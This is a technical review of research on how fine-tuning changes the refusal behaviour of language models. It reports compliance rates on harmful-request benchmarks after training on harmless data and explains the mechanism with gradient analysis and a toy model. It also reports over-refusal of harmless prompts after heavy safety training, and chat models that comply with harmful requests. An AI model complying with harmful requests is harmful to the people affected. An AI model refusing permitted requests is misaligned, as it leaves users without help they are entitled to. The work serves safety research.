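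Li and colleagues sorted tasks by how well the model could already predict the example responses. It predicted them best in mathematics, less well in medical reasoning, and worst in "figfont" puzzles, where the model has to read words drawn as large letters made of keyboard characters. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks for mathematics and ten for medical reasoning. For the puzzles, they are the percentage of exact matches.

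| Task | Mean token probability before training | Model | Untrained | Log-likelihood | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.81 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics | 0.76 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine | about 0.50 | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles | about 0.01 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Puzzles | about 0.01 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

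Training with log-likelihood gave clearly worse results than the other loss in mathematics, better results on the puzzles, and similar results in medicine. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, it cut Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 6.0 to 2.7.

Unlikely tokens explain both results. A strong model already predicts most of a worked solution, and many of the tokens it doesn't expect are mistakes or one writer's choice of wording. Log-likelihood pulls hardest on these tokens. When Li and colleagues kept log-likelihood but dropped every token with a probability below 0.2, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2, slightly better than with 1 − p. On the puzzles, nearly every correct token is unlikely at first, so a loss that ignores unlikely tokens gives the model almost nothing to learn from.

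There is less evidence for the weak end than for the strong end. Of the four models trained on the puzzles, only Qwen2.5-7B really learned to solve them, and the other three scored below 1.5% with either loss. Other experiments fit the same pattern. Log-likelihood also worked better for following instructions in languages with little training data, while 1 − p worked better for coding. The advantage of 1 − p in mathematics also widened as the models grew from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

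A developer rarely knows in advance which tokens are noise. Wang and colleagues propose a loss that adjusts to the model's predictions. It behaves like log-likelihood where they are spread over many tokens and like 1 − p where they are concentrated on a few. They report that it beat log-likelihood in nearly all the domains they tested, including strong and weak ones. Taheri and colleagues train the model to make the least useful 20 to 30% of tokens less likely. With Llama 3.1 8B, they report an 8.25% improvement over training on all tokens. Both groups were testing their own methods, and log-likelihood remains the default.

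The log-likelihood loss also helps teach behaviour that a model doesn't yet show. A model trained only to be helpful gives a low probability to "I'm sorry" as the reply to a harmful instruction. The loss has a large gradient on low-probability tokens, so a modest number of examples might be enough to change the model's behaviour.

### Teaching refusals by example

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured how many examples it takes to teach a model to respond safely. They started from base models without safety training, mainly the first LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. For their main dataset, they added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. To make the safety examples, they took questions that people had written to provoke harmful responses, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite them as instructions and write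 safe responses, and checked the responses, mostly refusals, by hand. They trained the models with LoRA for four epochs, using the ordinary log-likelihood loss.

Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers reviewed. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8% of the training set) reduced it substantially. General ability hardly changed. With 2,000 safety examples, the model scored 77.09 on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, compared with 77.16 without any.

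The main measure of harm was a model trained to score responses from 0 to 4. This scorer was trained only on conversations meant to provoke harm, and it also rated ordinary helpful answers as harmful, which would favor a model that refuses a lot. Bianchi and colleagues trained a second scorer with 2,000 helpful examples added and found the same pattern. OpenAI's moderation filter and a comparison by two of the researchers also gave consistent results, so the basic finding looks solid.

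The loss had no term for safety, so training made the refusals more probable in the same way as it did the Alpaca answers. The model also learned incidental features of the examples. When the researchers left the safety prompts as questions instead of rewriting them as instructions, the trained model complied with harmful instructions more often. Its refusals depended partly on the grammatical form of the prompt.

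Other chat models of the time show the same copying. MPT-7B-Chat trained partly on a dataset in which the assistant often dodges harmful questions by claiming not to understand them. Bianchi and colleagues found that the model often responded to malicious instructions in the same way and asked the user to rephrase. Vicuna trained on conversations with ChatGPT and learned some of ChatGPT's refusals, although nobody had assembled a safety dataset for it. Guanaco trained on volunteers' conversations that apparently included some refusals, and it gave 24 unsafe responses, compared with 44 from the Alpaca-trained LLaMA. Guanaco often warned that something might be illegal and then explained how to do it anyway.

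The models in these experiments had never learned to refuse. Adding refusals to the task data of a model that already refuses is a different use of the same loss.

### How too many refusals produce over-refusal

Bianchi and colleagues also gave their models 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as a question about killing weeds. The more safety examples a model had trained on, the more of these prompts it refused or treated as dangerous. The model trained on 2,000 safety examples did so in more than half of its responses, though those examples made up only about 9% of its training data. It still answered general instructions normally, so a developer who tested it only on everyday requests would have missed the change.

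Ren and Sutherland's formula suggests why. Each refusal in the training data makes opening words such as "I'm sorry" more likely on its own prompt, and K carries part of that increase over to similar prompts. A question about killing weeds shares words and structure with questions about killing people, so K is probably large between them. G depends only on the training example, and nothing else in the formula reflects that the question about weeds is harmless.

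*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to over-refusal but analyzes only the first token of the response, on the grounds that this token largely determines whether the model refuses. This simplification seems reasonable for the refusals in the 2023 study. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote all of them, and the ones that Bianchi and colleagues print open with an apology or with "As an AI language model". Training on hundreds of examples with such similar openings would raise the probability of the same few tokens.

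The 20,000 Alpaca examples train the model to answer, but few of them are likely to resemble the safe prompts in XSTest closely enough to stop the model from refusing those prompts. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their training data contained too few harmless requests with alarming words, like those in XSTest, paired with helpful answers. They didn't test this by training a model with such examples.

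## How far do refusals fall after training on harmless data?

Bianchi and colleagues put refusals into their training data to produce a model that refuses. A developer who adapts a finished chat model to a task usually adds none and relies on the model's existing refusals. In October 2023, Qi and colleagues published the first large test of how many of those refusals remain after such training.

They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca and, separately, on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 everyday instructions and answers from Databricks. They also connected the Llama model to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions and answers about pictures. The table gives the harmful-compliance rate on the 330 HEx-PHI requests.

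| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

A model's starting rate differs between datasets because each dataset has its own system prompt. Qi and colleagues used the same prompt before and after training, so the change within a row comes from the training. After training on Alpaca, the Llama model fulfilled about 53 of the 330 requests, up from one, but its average score on the judge's 1-to-5 scale was only 1.79.

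The Llama runs used Meta's recommended settings (a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 128 examples), so careless training can't explain the result.

In every pairing of model and dataset, refusals fell more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for most other categories. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these categories less well, or that the pretraining text may have differed between categories. The average can therefore hide a much larger change in a category that matters for a particular product.

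### One hundred examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that full fine-tuning had a larger effect on refusals when the dataset was smaller. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for five epochs on 100 or 5,000 of Alpaca's roughly 50,000 examples. GPT-4o mini judged the responses to the HEx-PHI requests. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%. The figures are averages over two runs.

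| Starting model | Training | Examples | Harmful-compliance rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 0 | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| | Full | 100 | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| | Full | 5,000 | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| | LoRA | 100 | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| | LoRA | 5,000 | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 0 | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| | Full | 100 | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| | Full | 5,000 | 57.9% | 50.6% |
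| | LoRA | 100 | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| | LoRA | 5,000 | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Five passes through 100 examples in batches of 20 make only 25 updates, yet they took the Llama model from refusing nearly everything on the list to fulfilling three quarters of it. Training on 100 Dolly examples had a similar effect, with Llama fulfilling 66.9% of the list and Qwen 73.6%.

However, this training was harsh. The same 25 updates lowered the Llama model's MMLU score by almost 14 points, and the full run on 5,000 examples left the score barely above chance. A developer who did any check of general ability would have rejected the model from the full run. The learning rate for full fine-tuning was 5 × 10⁻⁵, two and a half times the rate Meta recommended for Llama 2.

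General damage to the model doesn't fully explain the fall in refusals, though. The Qwen model lost less than 5 points on MMLU after 100 examples, yet its harmful-compliance rate rose by 56 points. Guo and colleagues also trained each starting model to answer school-science questions from the SciQ dataset, then fine-tuned it on the same 100 Alpaca examples. SciQ accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4% for Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% for Qwen. Refusals were much more fragile than this other recently trained behaviour, which Guo and colleagues attribute to changes in the last layers of the model.

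The comparison between full fine-tuning and LoRA is less clear than it looks in the table. The LoRA runs used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and batches of 32. LoRA normally uses a higher rate than full fine-tuning because the rate applies to two small added matrices instead of the original weights, so the two methods' rates can't be compared directly. Guo and colleagues also don't report how well each model learned the Alpaca task. LoRA on 100 examples made about 20 updates and changed the MMLU score by less than half a point, so it may have kept the refusals only because it changed the model very little. A fair test would train a model with each method until both reached the same loss on held-out Alpaca examples, then compare their refusals.

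The LoRA run on 5,000 examples is more worrying for an ordinary developer. The Llama model fulfilled 44.8% of the harmful requests but kept nearly all of its MMLU score, so it would have passed a normal quality check. The same recipe raised the Qwen model's rate only from 7.3% to 9.1%, even though the two models are of similar size and started from similar rates.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals in models that started with a low harmful-compliance rate. Guo and colleagues gave some copies of the Llama model extra safety training on 256 examples, which reduced this rate to zero. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 85.7%, higher than for the model without the extra training. LoRA on the same 100 examples raised it to 24.5%, compared with 2.4% for the model without the extra training. Copies with extra safety training on about 10,000 examples had lower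 rates, at 59.6% after full fine-tuning and 11.0% after LoRA, but the LoRA rate was still above 2.4%. Another copy learned to refuse through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and its rate rose from zero to 67.0% after 100 examples.

Guo and colleagues also tested the copy trained on 10,000 safety examples on StrongREJECT, another collection of harmful requests. The ordinary chat model gave a safe response to 44.8% of these requests. The extra safety training raised this to 90.5%, and fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples brought it back to 47.0%. A little harmless data therefore undid the added safety training on both lists, but it left the model far less safe than the ordinary chat model only on HEx-PHI.

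### How much do the settings matter?

Qi and colleagues had already tried other settings when fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca. Raising the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and reducing the batch size to 64, 32 or 16 generally led to more harmful answers. They suggest that larger and less stable updates pull the model further from its safety training.

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage that other papers attribute to fine-tuning itself. They began with full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7b-Chat at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, with batches of 8 examples on each of two processors. They then varied the learning rate, batch size, number of gradient accumulation steps and number of epochs, adding epochs when a setting made the model learn more slowly.

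On 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, the best settings reduced the share of unsafe responses from 15.96% to 4.62% for the model trained on Dolly, and from 18.46% to 8.08% for the one trained on Alpaca. Scores on MT-Bench, in which a judging model rates answers to ordinary questions from 1 to 10, rose from 4.46 to 4.89 for Dolly and fell from 4.98 to 4.67 for Alpaca. Two other models trained on Dolly started with much higher shares of unsafe responses, which fell from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Microsoft's Phi-3. Across all four comparisons, better settings eliminated 56% to 79% of unsafe responses.

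These reductions are large, but they look better than they are for three reasons. Kim and colleagues don't include the starting models in their tables, so we can't tell how close the tuned models came to full recovery. If they chose the best settings by the score on the same 520 requests, the best score is partly luck. The tuned models also did worse on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with the Llama model's score falling from 80.5% to 74.8% and the Qwen model's from 88.6% to 80.0%, so some of the gain in safety is probably over-refusal.

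The main results also come from a search for stock refusal phrases, which can overcount or undercount refusals. But scoring with GPT-4o as a judge showed an effect in the same direction. The Dolly model's average harm score fell from 1.59 to 1.34, on a scale where 1 is safest.

The effects of batch size, gradient accumulation and the number of updates are hard to separate. Accumulating gradients over four batches before each update amounts to using one batch four times as large. When the number of epochs is fixed, smaller batches mean more updates. One epoch of Dolly makes about 900 updates with 16 examples per batch and about 113 with 128. If a study compares these two batch sizes after one epoch, the model trained with smaller batches has also had eight times as many updates, each based on a noisier estimate of the gradient.

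Kim and colleagues tested the effect of training for more epochs. At a high learning rate, the model lost many refusals early, and further epochs made little difference. At a lower rate, the share of unsafe responses fell from 15.56% to 8.56% with similar MT-Bench scores. More updates can therefore be safer than fewer if each one is small enough. Qi and colleagues also found that extra epochs on Alpaca didn't reliably raise the harmful-compliance rate, though they suspected that the model had overfitted and become worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones.

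The common factor in these settings is probably how far they let the weights move. In Kim and colleagues' runs, models whose weights ended up further from the starting model tended to give more unsafe responses. Kim and colleagues also added random noise to a model's weights without any training. At a certain level of noise, the refusals had disappeared while scores on ordinary questions were falling only slowly. So a change in the weights can damage refusals even if it has nothing to do with Alpaca or helpfulness.

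This would also explain why LoRA did well. In Kim and colleagues' comparison on Dolly, 3.7% of responses on AdvBench were unsafe after training with LoRA, slightly fewer than after the best full fine-tuning. With gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradient in each update, 9.6% were unsafe.

Their own proposal is to keep a running average of the weights during training, called an exponential moving average:

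θ_avg ← η · θ_avg + (1 − η) · θ

Here θ stands for the current weights and θ_avg for the average, which begins at the starting model. With η = 0.25, the averaged model trained on Dolly gave 2.7% unsafe responses and had an MT-Bench score of 4.33. Kim and colleagues say this is because the average retains knowledge from the starting model. The formula as written doesn't support that explanation, because at this η the starting model's share of the average shrinks to a quarter at every update and is below 0.1% after five. Either the code weights the two terms differently from the formula, or something else preserves the refusals. The measured result may still be right, but a developer who copied the formula might not reproduce it.

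The distance the weights move also does not by itself explain the gap between the first two studies. With the AdamW optimiser, the learning rate roughly limits how far a weight moves in one update. Guo and colleagues' 25 updates at 5 × 10⁻⁵ could move each weight by about 0.00125. One epoch of Alpaca at Meta's settings makes about 390 updates at 2 × 10⁻⁵, which could move each weight by about 0.0078, six times as far. Yet the shorter run ended at 75.4% and the longer one at 16.1%.

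Repetition is one possible reason. Five passes through the same 100 examples may keep pushing the weights in the same direction, while pushes from 50,000 different examples partly cancel. Llama 2 may also have been harder to change than Llama 3.1, and the two studies used different judges. The studies have no model in common, so we can't tell from their results which of these matters most. The choice of data also matters. When Kim and colleagues trained on 15,000 examples from Orca, another general instruction set, they counted no unsafe responses.

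### Other languages

All these tests used English for both the training data and the harmful requests. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, varied both. They generated 1,000 harmless examples in the style of Dolly and translated them into eight languages, from Chinese and Spanish to Irish and Tagalog. They used LoRA to train six small chat models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on each language. They did every run with three random seeds.

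They tested with the 440 requests of SORRY-Bench, which cover 44 topics, and had native speakers correct the translations. A judging model made a yes-or-no decision on whether each response complied, unlike in the HEx-PHI results that use a threshold of 5. The starting compliance rates are also much higher than in those results.

The table gives compliance with the English requests for the smallest model in each family. LoRA multiplies its small addition to the weights by a constant, and Hawkins and colleagues tried a weaker setting of 2 and a stronger one of 8.

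| Model | Training language | Before | After, constant 2 | After, constant 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% | 44.1% | 65.5% |
| | Portuguese | 30.2% | 36.8% | 72.0% |
| | Hindi | 30.2% | 44.8% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% | 35.0% | 38.4% |
| | Portuguese | 34.5% | 42.1% | 49.5% |
| | Hindi | 34.5% | 43.0% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% | 66.8% | 69.8% |
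| | Portuguese | 83.2% | 68.6% | 72.5% |
| | Hindi | 83.2% | 46.0% | 36.5% |

For Gemma and Llama, the stronger constant always led to more compliance than the gentle one, which agrees with the other evidence on settings. But compliance still rose with the gentle constant, and for Gemma even one epoch on 1,000 English examples raised it by 14 points.

The larger models changed less, and a developer who tested only in English could miss the change completely. Gemma-3-4B's compliance with English requests hardly changed after English training and mostly fell after training in other languages. But after Portuguese training, it complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as before. Across all models and languages, training and testing in another language produced a larger relative change than training and testing in English in two thirds of cases. This is partly because most models complied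 less in other languages before the training, so the same number of extra answers is a larger relative increase.

Qwen3-0.6B instead became less likely to comply with harmful requests after training, but this probably isn't an improvement in safety. The model also became less likely to answer harmless prompts, which suggests that it was breaking down. Longer training made such drops in compliance more common. After five epochs, compliance with harmful requests often fell to zero, which Hawkins and colleagues take as a sign that the models had stopped working.

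Translation quality also complicates the comparison, so the Irish results are weak evidence about the effect of the language itself. Reviewers found that 17% of the sampled Irish training examples were wrong, compared with 1% or 2% in the other translated sets. The judge read machine translations of the responses, and only 74% of those from Irish and Tagalog were accurate.

The model families split the same way in a smaller test on models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, which used English and Hindi training and the gentle constant. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with more English requests, while two Qwen models complied with fewer. English training raised this Llama model's compliance more than Hindi training did, the opposite of the result for the 1-billion-parameter model.

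### When a damaged model looks unsafe

A model that has stopped working neither refuses nor helps, so its score depends on the judge. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, show that this can badly distort a result. They trained four chat models with LoRA on tasks with checkable answers so that they could choose the version with the highest accuracy on held-out questions, which is the one a developer would keep.

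The tasks were GSM8K (maths problems), Science10k (10,000 science questions with worked reasoning), BoolQ (yes/no questions) and ARC (multiple-choice science questions whose example responses are a single letter). Vishnubhotla and colleagues then gave each model 1,840 harmful requests from several collections. Llama Guard 3, a model Meta trained to detect harmful content, judged the responses. The table gives the percentage it flagged.

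| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| BoolQ | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| ARC | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |

The ARC figures for the two Qwen models probably overstate the loss of safety. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues read outputs from such models, they found many that consisted of a single letter, because the models had learned to answer every request, even a harmful one, in the format of the training data. A reply of "C" to a request for harmful instructions helps nobody, but Llama Guard flagged many of these replies as unsafe, probably because its own training data contained nothing like them.

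Other judging methods would score the same reply differently. A search for refusal phrases would count "C" as compliance, while Qi and colleagues' GPT-4 judge probably wouldn't count it as harmful. Two papers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the safety of the same broken model.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend measuring the perplexity of the responses to the harmful requests. They do this with GPT-2, an older language model, which gives incoherent text a low probability and therefore a high perplexity. For Qwen3-4B, versions whose responses had higher perplexity also had higher harm scores. They also suggest rewriting the harmful requests in the format of the training task, for instance as multiple-choice questions, to test what the model would do in actual use.

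This objection applies most to Guo and colleagues' Llama model after full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, whose MMLU score was close to guessing, and to the models that Hawkins and colleagues trained for five epochs. It doesn't explain the LoRA run that reached 44.8%, since that model scored almost as well as before on general tests. It probably doesn't explain Qi and colleagues' results either, because Alpaca trains a model to write full answers and their judging criteria required the response to fulfil the request.

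Even when a model's answers are coherent, counting refusals and counting harmful answers can lead to opposite conclusions about its safety. For models trained on about 15,000 Alpaca examples, Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard, which scores harmfulness, with the SORRY-Bench judge, which scores whether the model complied. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, because a model can respond to a dangerous question with safe information. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, compliance often rose while harmfulness fell as training continued.

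Whether harmful responses rise or fall can also depend on which requests are used for testing. After training on GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave fewer harmful responses than the starting model on SORRY-Bench, but more on 500 clearly malicious requests from the BeaverTails collection.

In most of these runs, harmfulness rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the task kept improving. This is encouraging for developers, because they usually keep a version from late in training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues say the reason for the recovery isn't clear. The models' rising accuracy makes a complete breakdown an unlikely explanation, but a model can do well on its task and still have become worse at everything else, including answering harmful requests.

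### What a developer should expect

Refusals change least when a developer uses LoRA to train on a narrow task with written-out answers and keeps the version with the best held-out accuracy. Based on the GSM8K and Science10k results, it is reasonable to expect the refusal rate of a model with about 8 billion parameters to rise or fall by two or three points. Smaller models are less predictable, and training on one-letter answers can make the measurement meaningless.

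LoRA on thousands of general instructions is riskier. In Guo and colleagues' runs on 5,000 examples, one model ended with a harmful-compliance rate of 9.1% and another with 44.8%, and a developer could not have predicted these outcomes from the starting rates. For full fine-tuning at recommended settings, the Llama 2 results suggest a rate between 10% and 20%, which careful tuning might cut by half or more. With a high learning rate and small batches, the model may fulfil most harmful requests, even after a few dozen updates.

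The studies used different judges and lists of requests, so these ranges are only a rough guide to how serious the problem may be. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for the largest current models. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more refusals than Llama-2-7b-Chat on the two datasets used for both models, so its developer's greater resources didn't prevent the loss. But it is a single model from 2023, trained with settings that OpenAI mostly chose, so it gives little basis for predicting how a 2026 frontier model would respond.

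## Why can a loss that never mentions refusals change them?

Qi and colleagues trained their models to minimise the sum of the log-likelihood losses on the example answers. This sum has no term that grows when the model's other responses change.

When the data is harmless, the loss sums only over harmless prompts. Two models that give the example answers the same probabilities therefore have the same loss, even if one refuses every harmful request and the other fulfils them all. Both can exist because a network with billions of weights can fit a small dataset in many ways. Qi and colleagues point out that such networks can even fit randomly labelled data.

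A retention term would have to measure the old behaviour somehow. *MIXSD* (2026), a study of teaching new facts to models, defines forgetting as

forgetting = L_ref(after training) − L_ref(before training)

where L_ref is the average log-likelihood loss on prompts and responses typical of the original model. For refusals, this reference set would contain harmful requests paired with the starting model's own refusals. Ordinary SFT never computes that loss, so no update corrects a rise in it.

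Training on harmless prompts can change refusals only because different prompts use the same weights. If a model kept its response to each prompt in separate weights, like a lookup table, this training would leave every refusal unchanged, even though the objective would still have no term for refusals. The missing term alone therefore can't explain why a model stops refusing.

### The effect of one step

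Let (x, y) be a harmless prompt and its example answer, z a harmful prompt, and r a refusal. One training step of size h on the harmless example changes the weights θ to

θ′ = θ + h ∇ log p(y | x)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. To find what this does to the refusal, multiply each weight's change by the sensitivity of log p(r | z) to that weight, and add up the results. This gives

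change in log p(r | z) ≈ h ⟨∇ log p(r | z), ∇ log p(y | x)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The approximation leaves out terms of order h². *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) uses the same expansion. For a single token, Ren and Sutherland's formula splits this inner product into the three factors A, K and G.

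The sign of the inner product determines what happens to the refusal:

- If it is negative, the changes that make the harmless answer more likely make the refusal less likely.
- If it is positive, training on the harmless example strengthens the refusal. This might happen when the example answer is itself cautious and shares wording with refusals.
- If it is zero, a small step has almost no effect on the refusal. Either the two gradients involve different weights, or their contributions cancel.

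Research on continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another, has used this quantity for years. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) defined helpful and harmful effects between examples by the inner product of their gradients, and traced both to shared weights. *Does RoBERTa Perform Better than BERT in Continual Learning* (2024) adds that the expected inner product for unrelated tasks is zero. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) reports image classifiers for which it is zero by construction. Different tasks used separate rows of the final layer, so their gradients in that layer never overlapped, and a method for removing conflicts between them had nothing to remove.

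The inner product is the same whichever example comes first. If a step on the harmless answer weakens the refusal, a step of the same size on the refusal weakens the harmless answer by the same amount, again up to terms of order h². Over-refusal looks like this second case. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* trains Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, and tracks the total probability that the model gives to a fixed set of refusals. For the prompt "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms", this total reached about 10% in the early and middle part of training. This is only one prompt, but it shows that learning to refuse can affect a request with nothing alarming in it.

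### A toy model

A toy model with two weights illustrates the argument. The weight b sets the general tendency to answer, and the harm weight c reduces that tendency on harmful prompts. The model answers a harmless prompt with probability sigmoid(b) and a harmful one with probability sigmoid(b − c), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ), and otherwise refuses. The harm weight starts at 5.

Training on answered harmless prompts raises b:

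| b | Harmless prompts answered | Loss on harmless prompts | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.049 | 11.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 50.0% |

The harm weight c doesn't appear in the loss on harmless prompts, so its gradient is zero and it stays at 5. A model with b = 5 and c = 8 would have the same training loss of 0.007 and would still answer only 4.7% of harmful prompts, but training doesn't raise c to 8.

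We can check the one-step formula at b = 2. The gradient of the harmless answer's log-probability with respect to b is 1 − sigmoid(2), or 0.119, and the gradient of the refusal's log-probability is −sigmoid(−3), or −0.047. Their product is −0.0057, so a step with h = 1 should lower the refusal's log-probability by 0.0057. It actually falls by 0.0060.

If the training data also includes one refused harmful prompt for every answered harmless one, both weights rise. At the start, the refusal pushes b down and c up, each with a force of 0.047, while the harmless answer still pushes b up with a force of 0.119. By the time b reaches 5, the harm weight c is about 10.4, and the model answers fewer than 0.5% of harmful prompts. The model still becomes more willing to answer, but the refusal examples supply the missing gradient for the weight that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

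### Does the argument fit real models?

The argument shows only that refusals can disappear. Training on harmless data can also produce positive inner products, and some of the measured results were in that direction. For example, Qwen3-4B gave harmful responses less often after Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned it on GSM8K.

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* reports measurements of the sign during training. Its researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and on a dataset for writing SQL database queries. At each step, they compared the gradient for the task with the gradient for a set of refusals. They used cosine similarity, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of both gradients. The similarity swung around zero and was more often negative than positive. On HEx-PHI, harmful compliance rose in all six runs with these two datasets, as mostly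 negative products would predict:

| Starting model | Before | After 5 epochs of maths | After 5 epochs of SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 7.6% | 28.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 29.4% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 14.5% | 21.8% or 27.0% |

The paper gives two different figures for the last run. The SQL dataset has about ten times as many examples, so training on it takes about ten times as many updates per epoch. The larger rise after SQL training therefore doesn't show that SQL conflicts more with refusing.

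A cosine near zero is also hard to interpret, because almost any two vectors in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly at right angles. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports cosines of about 0.006 over all of a model's weights, even where significant correlations existed. The effect of training also depends on the lengths of the gradients and the number of updates, so many slightly negative products can add up to a large change.

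In the toy model, every prompt uses the same b, which is the strongest possible sharing. In a real model, the weights that make an SQL query more likely could have little to do with whether the model refuses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* measured the size of K, the factor that carries the effect of one prompt over to another, and the results suggest that the amount of sharing depends on the prompts. K was particularly large between harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful, and it stayed fairly stable during training. But the size of K has no sign, so it can't show whether an update would strengthen or weaken a refusal. Selecting training data by gradient similarity relies on these differences in how much examples share.

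A more serious problem is that gradients are small when a response is already likely. The toy model starts by refusing 12% of harmless prompts, so b can still rise quickly. A finished chat model already answers nearly all ordinary requests. With h = 1, moving b from 2 to 3 takes about 13 updates, but moving it from 4 to 5 takes about 94. The toy model therefore predicts that a chat model would change slowly, but the Llama model trained by Guo and colleagues lost most of its refusals in 25 updates. Learning to answer more often is unlikely to explain that run.

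The larger gradients could come from the wording of the examples. A chat model can be nearly certain to answer a question and still give a low probability to the exact answer in the dataset. The unlikely tokens in that answer produce large gradients. *MIXSD* proposes that learning such tokens causes most forgetting because it disturbs earlier behaviour, while likely tokens need little change to the weights.

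Its experiments partly support this. The *MIXSD* team taught invented facts to three Qwen3 models, using either fixed target answers or answers that the model wrote itself after seeing the correct one. They then averaged the models' scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge:

| Model | Before training | Fixed answers | Model's own wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.5 | 14.3 | 8.6 |
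| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 82.6 | 43.2 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2 | 46.1 | 66.7 |

All six trained models recalled at least 96% of the new facts, so the two larger models didn't keep their abilities by learning less. But the smallest model did worse with its own wording, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. None of these tests measured refusals either.

### Where the one-step formula fails

Fine-tuning takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way. In the toy model at b = 2, the refusal's log-probability falls by 0.047 for each unit that b rises. If that rate stayed the same, the model would answer about 17% of harmful prompts at b = 5, not 50%. The rate grows because the refusal becomes less likely as b rises. Recomputing the gradients at every step would give the correct percentage, but a developer who measured them only once, before training, would badly underestimate the damage.

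Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested how far ahead early measurements can predict forgetting. In their main set-up, they taught a model invented facts and then trained it on other facts with LoRA. For 64 of the original facts, they tracked the margin, the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the strongest alternative. A fact counts as forgotten when its margin falls below zero.

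Before the test runs, Su and Zhang changed the weights slightly, replayed the training and recorded how the margins changed. From this they built a first-order model, which assumes, like the inner-product formula, that the effect is proportional to the change in the weights. Its predictions for other small changes had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 with the actual effects, for language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

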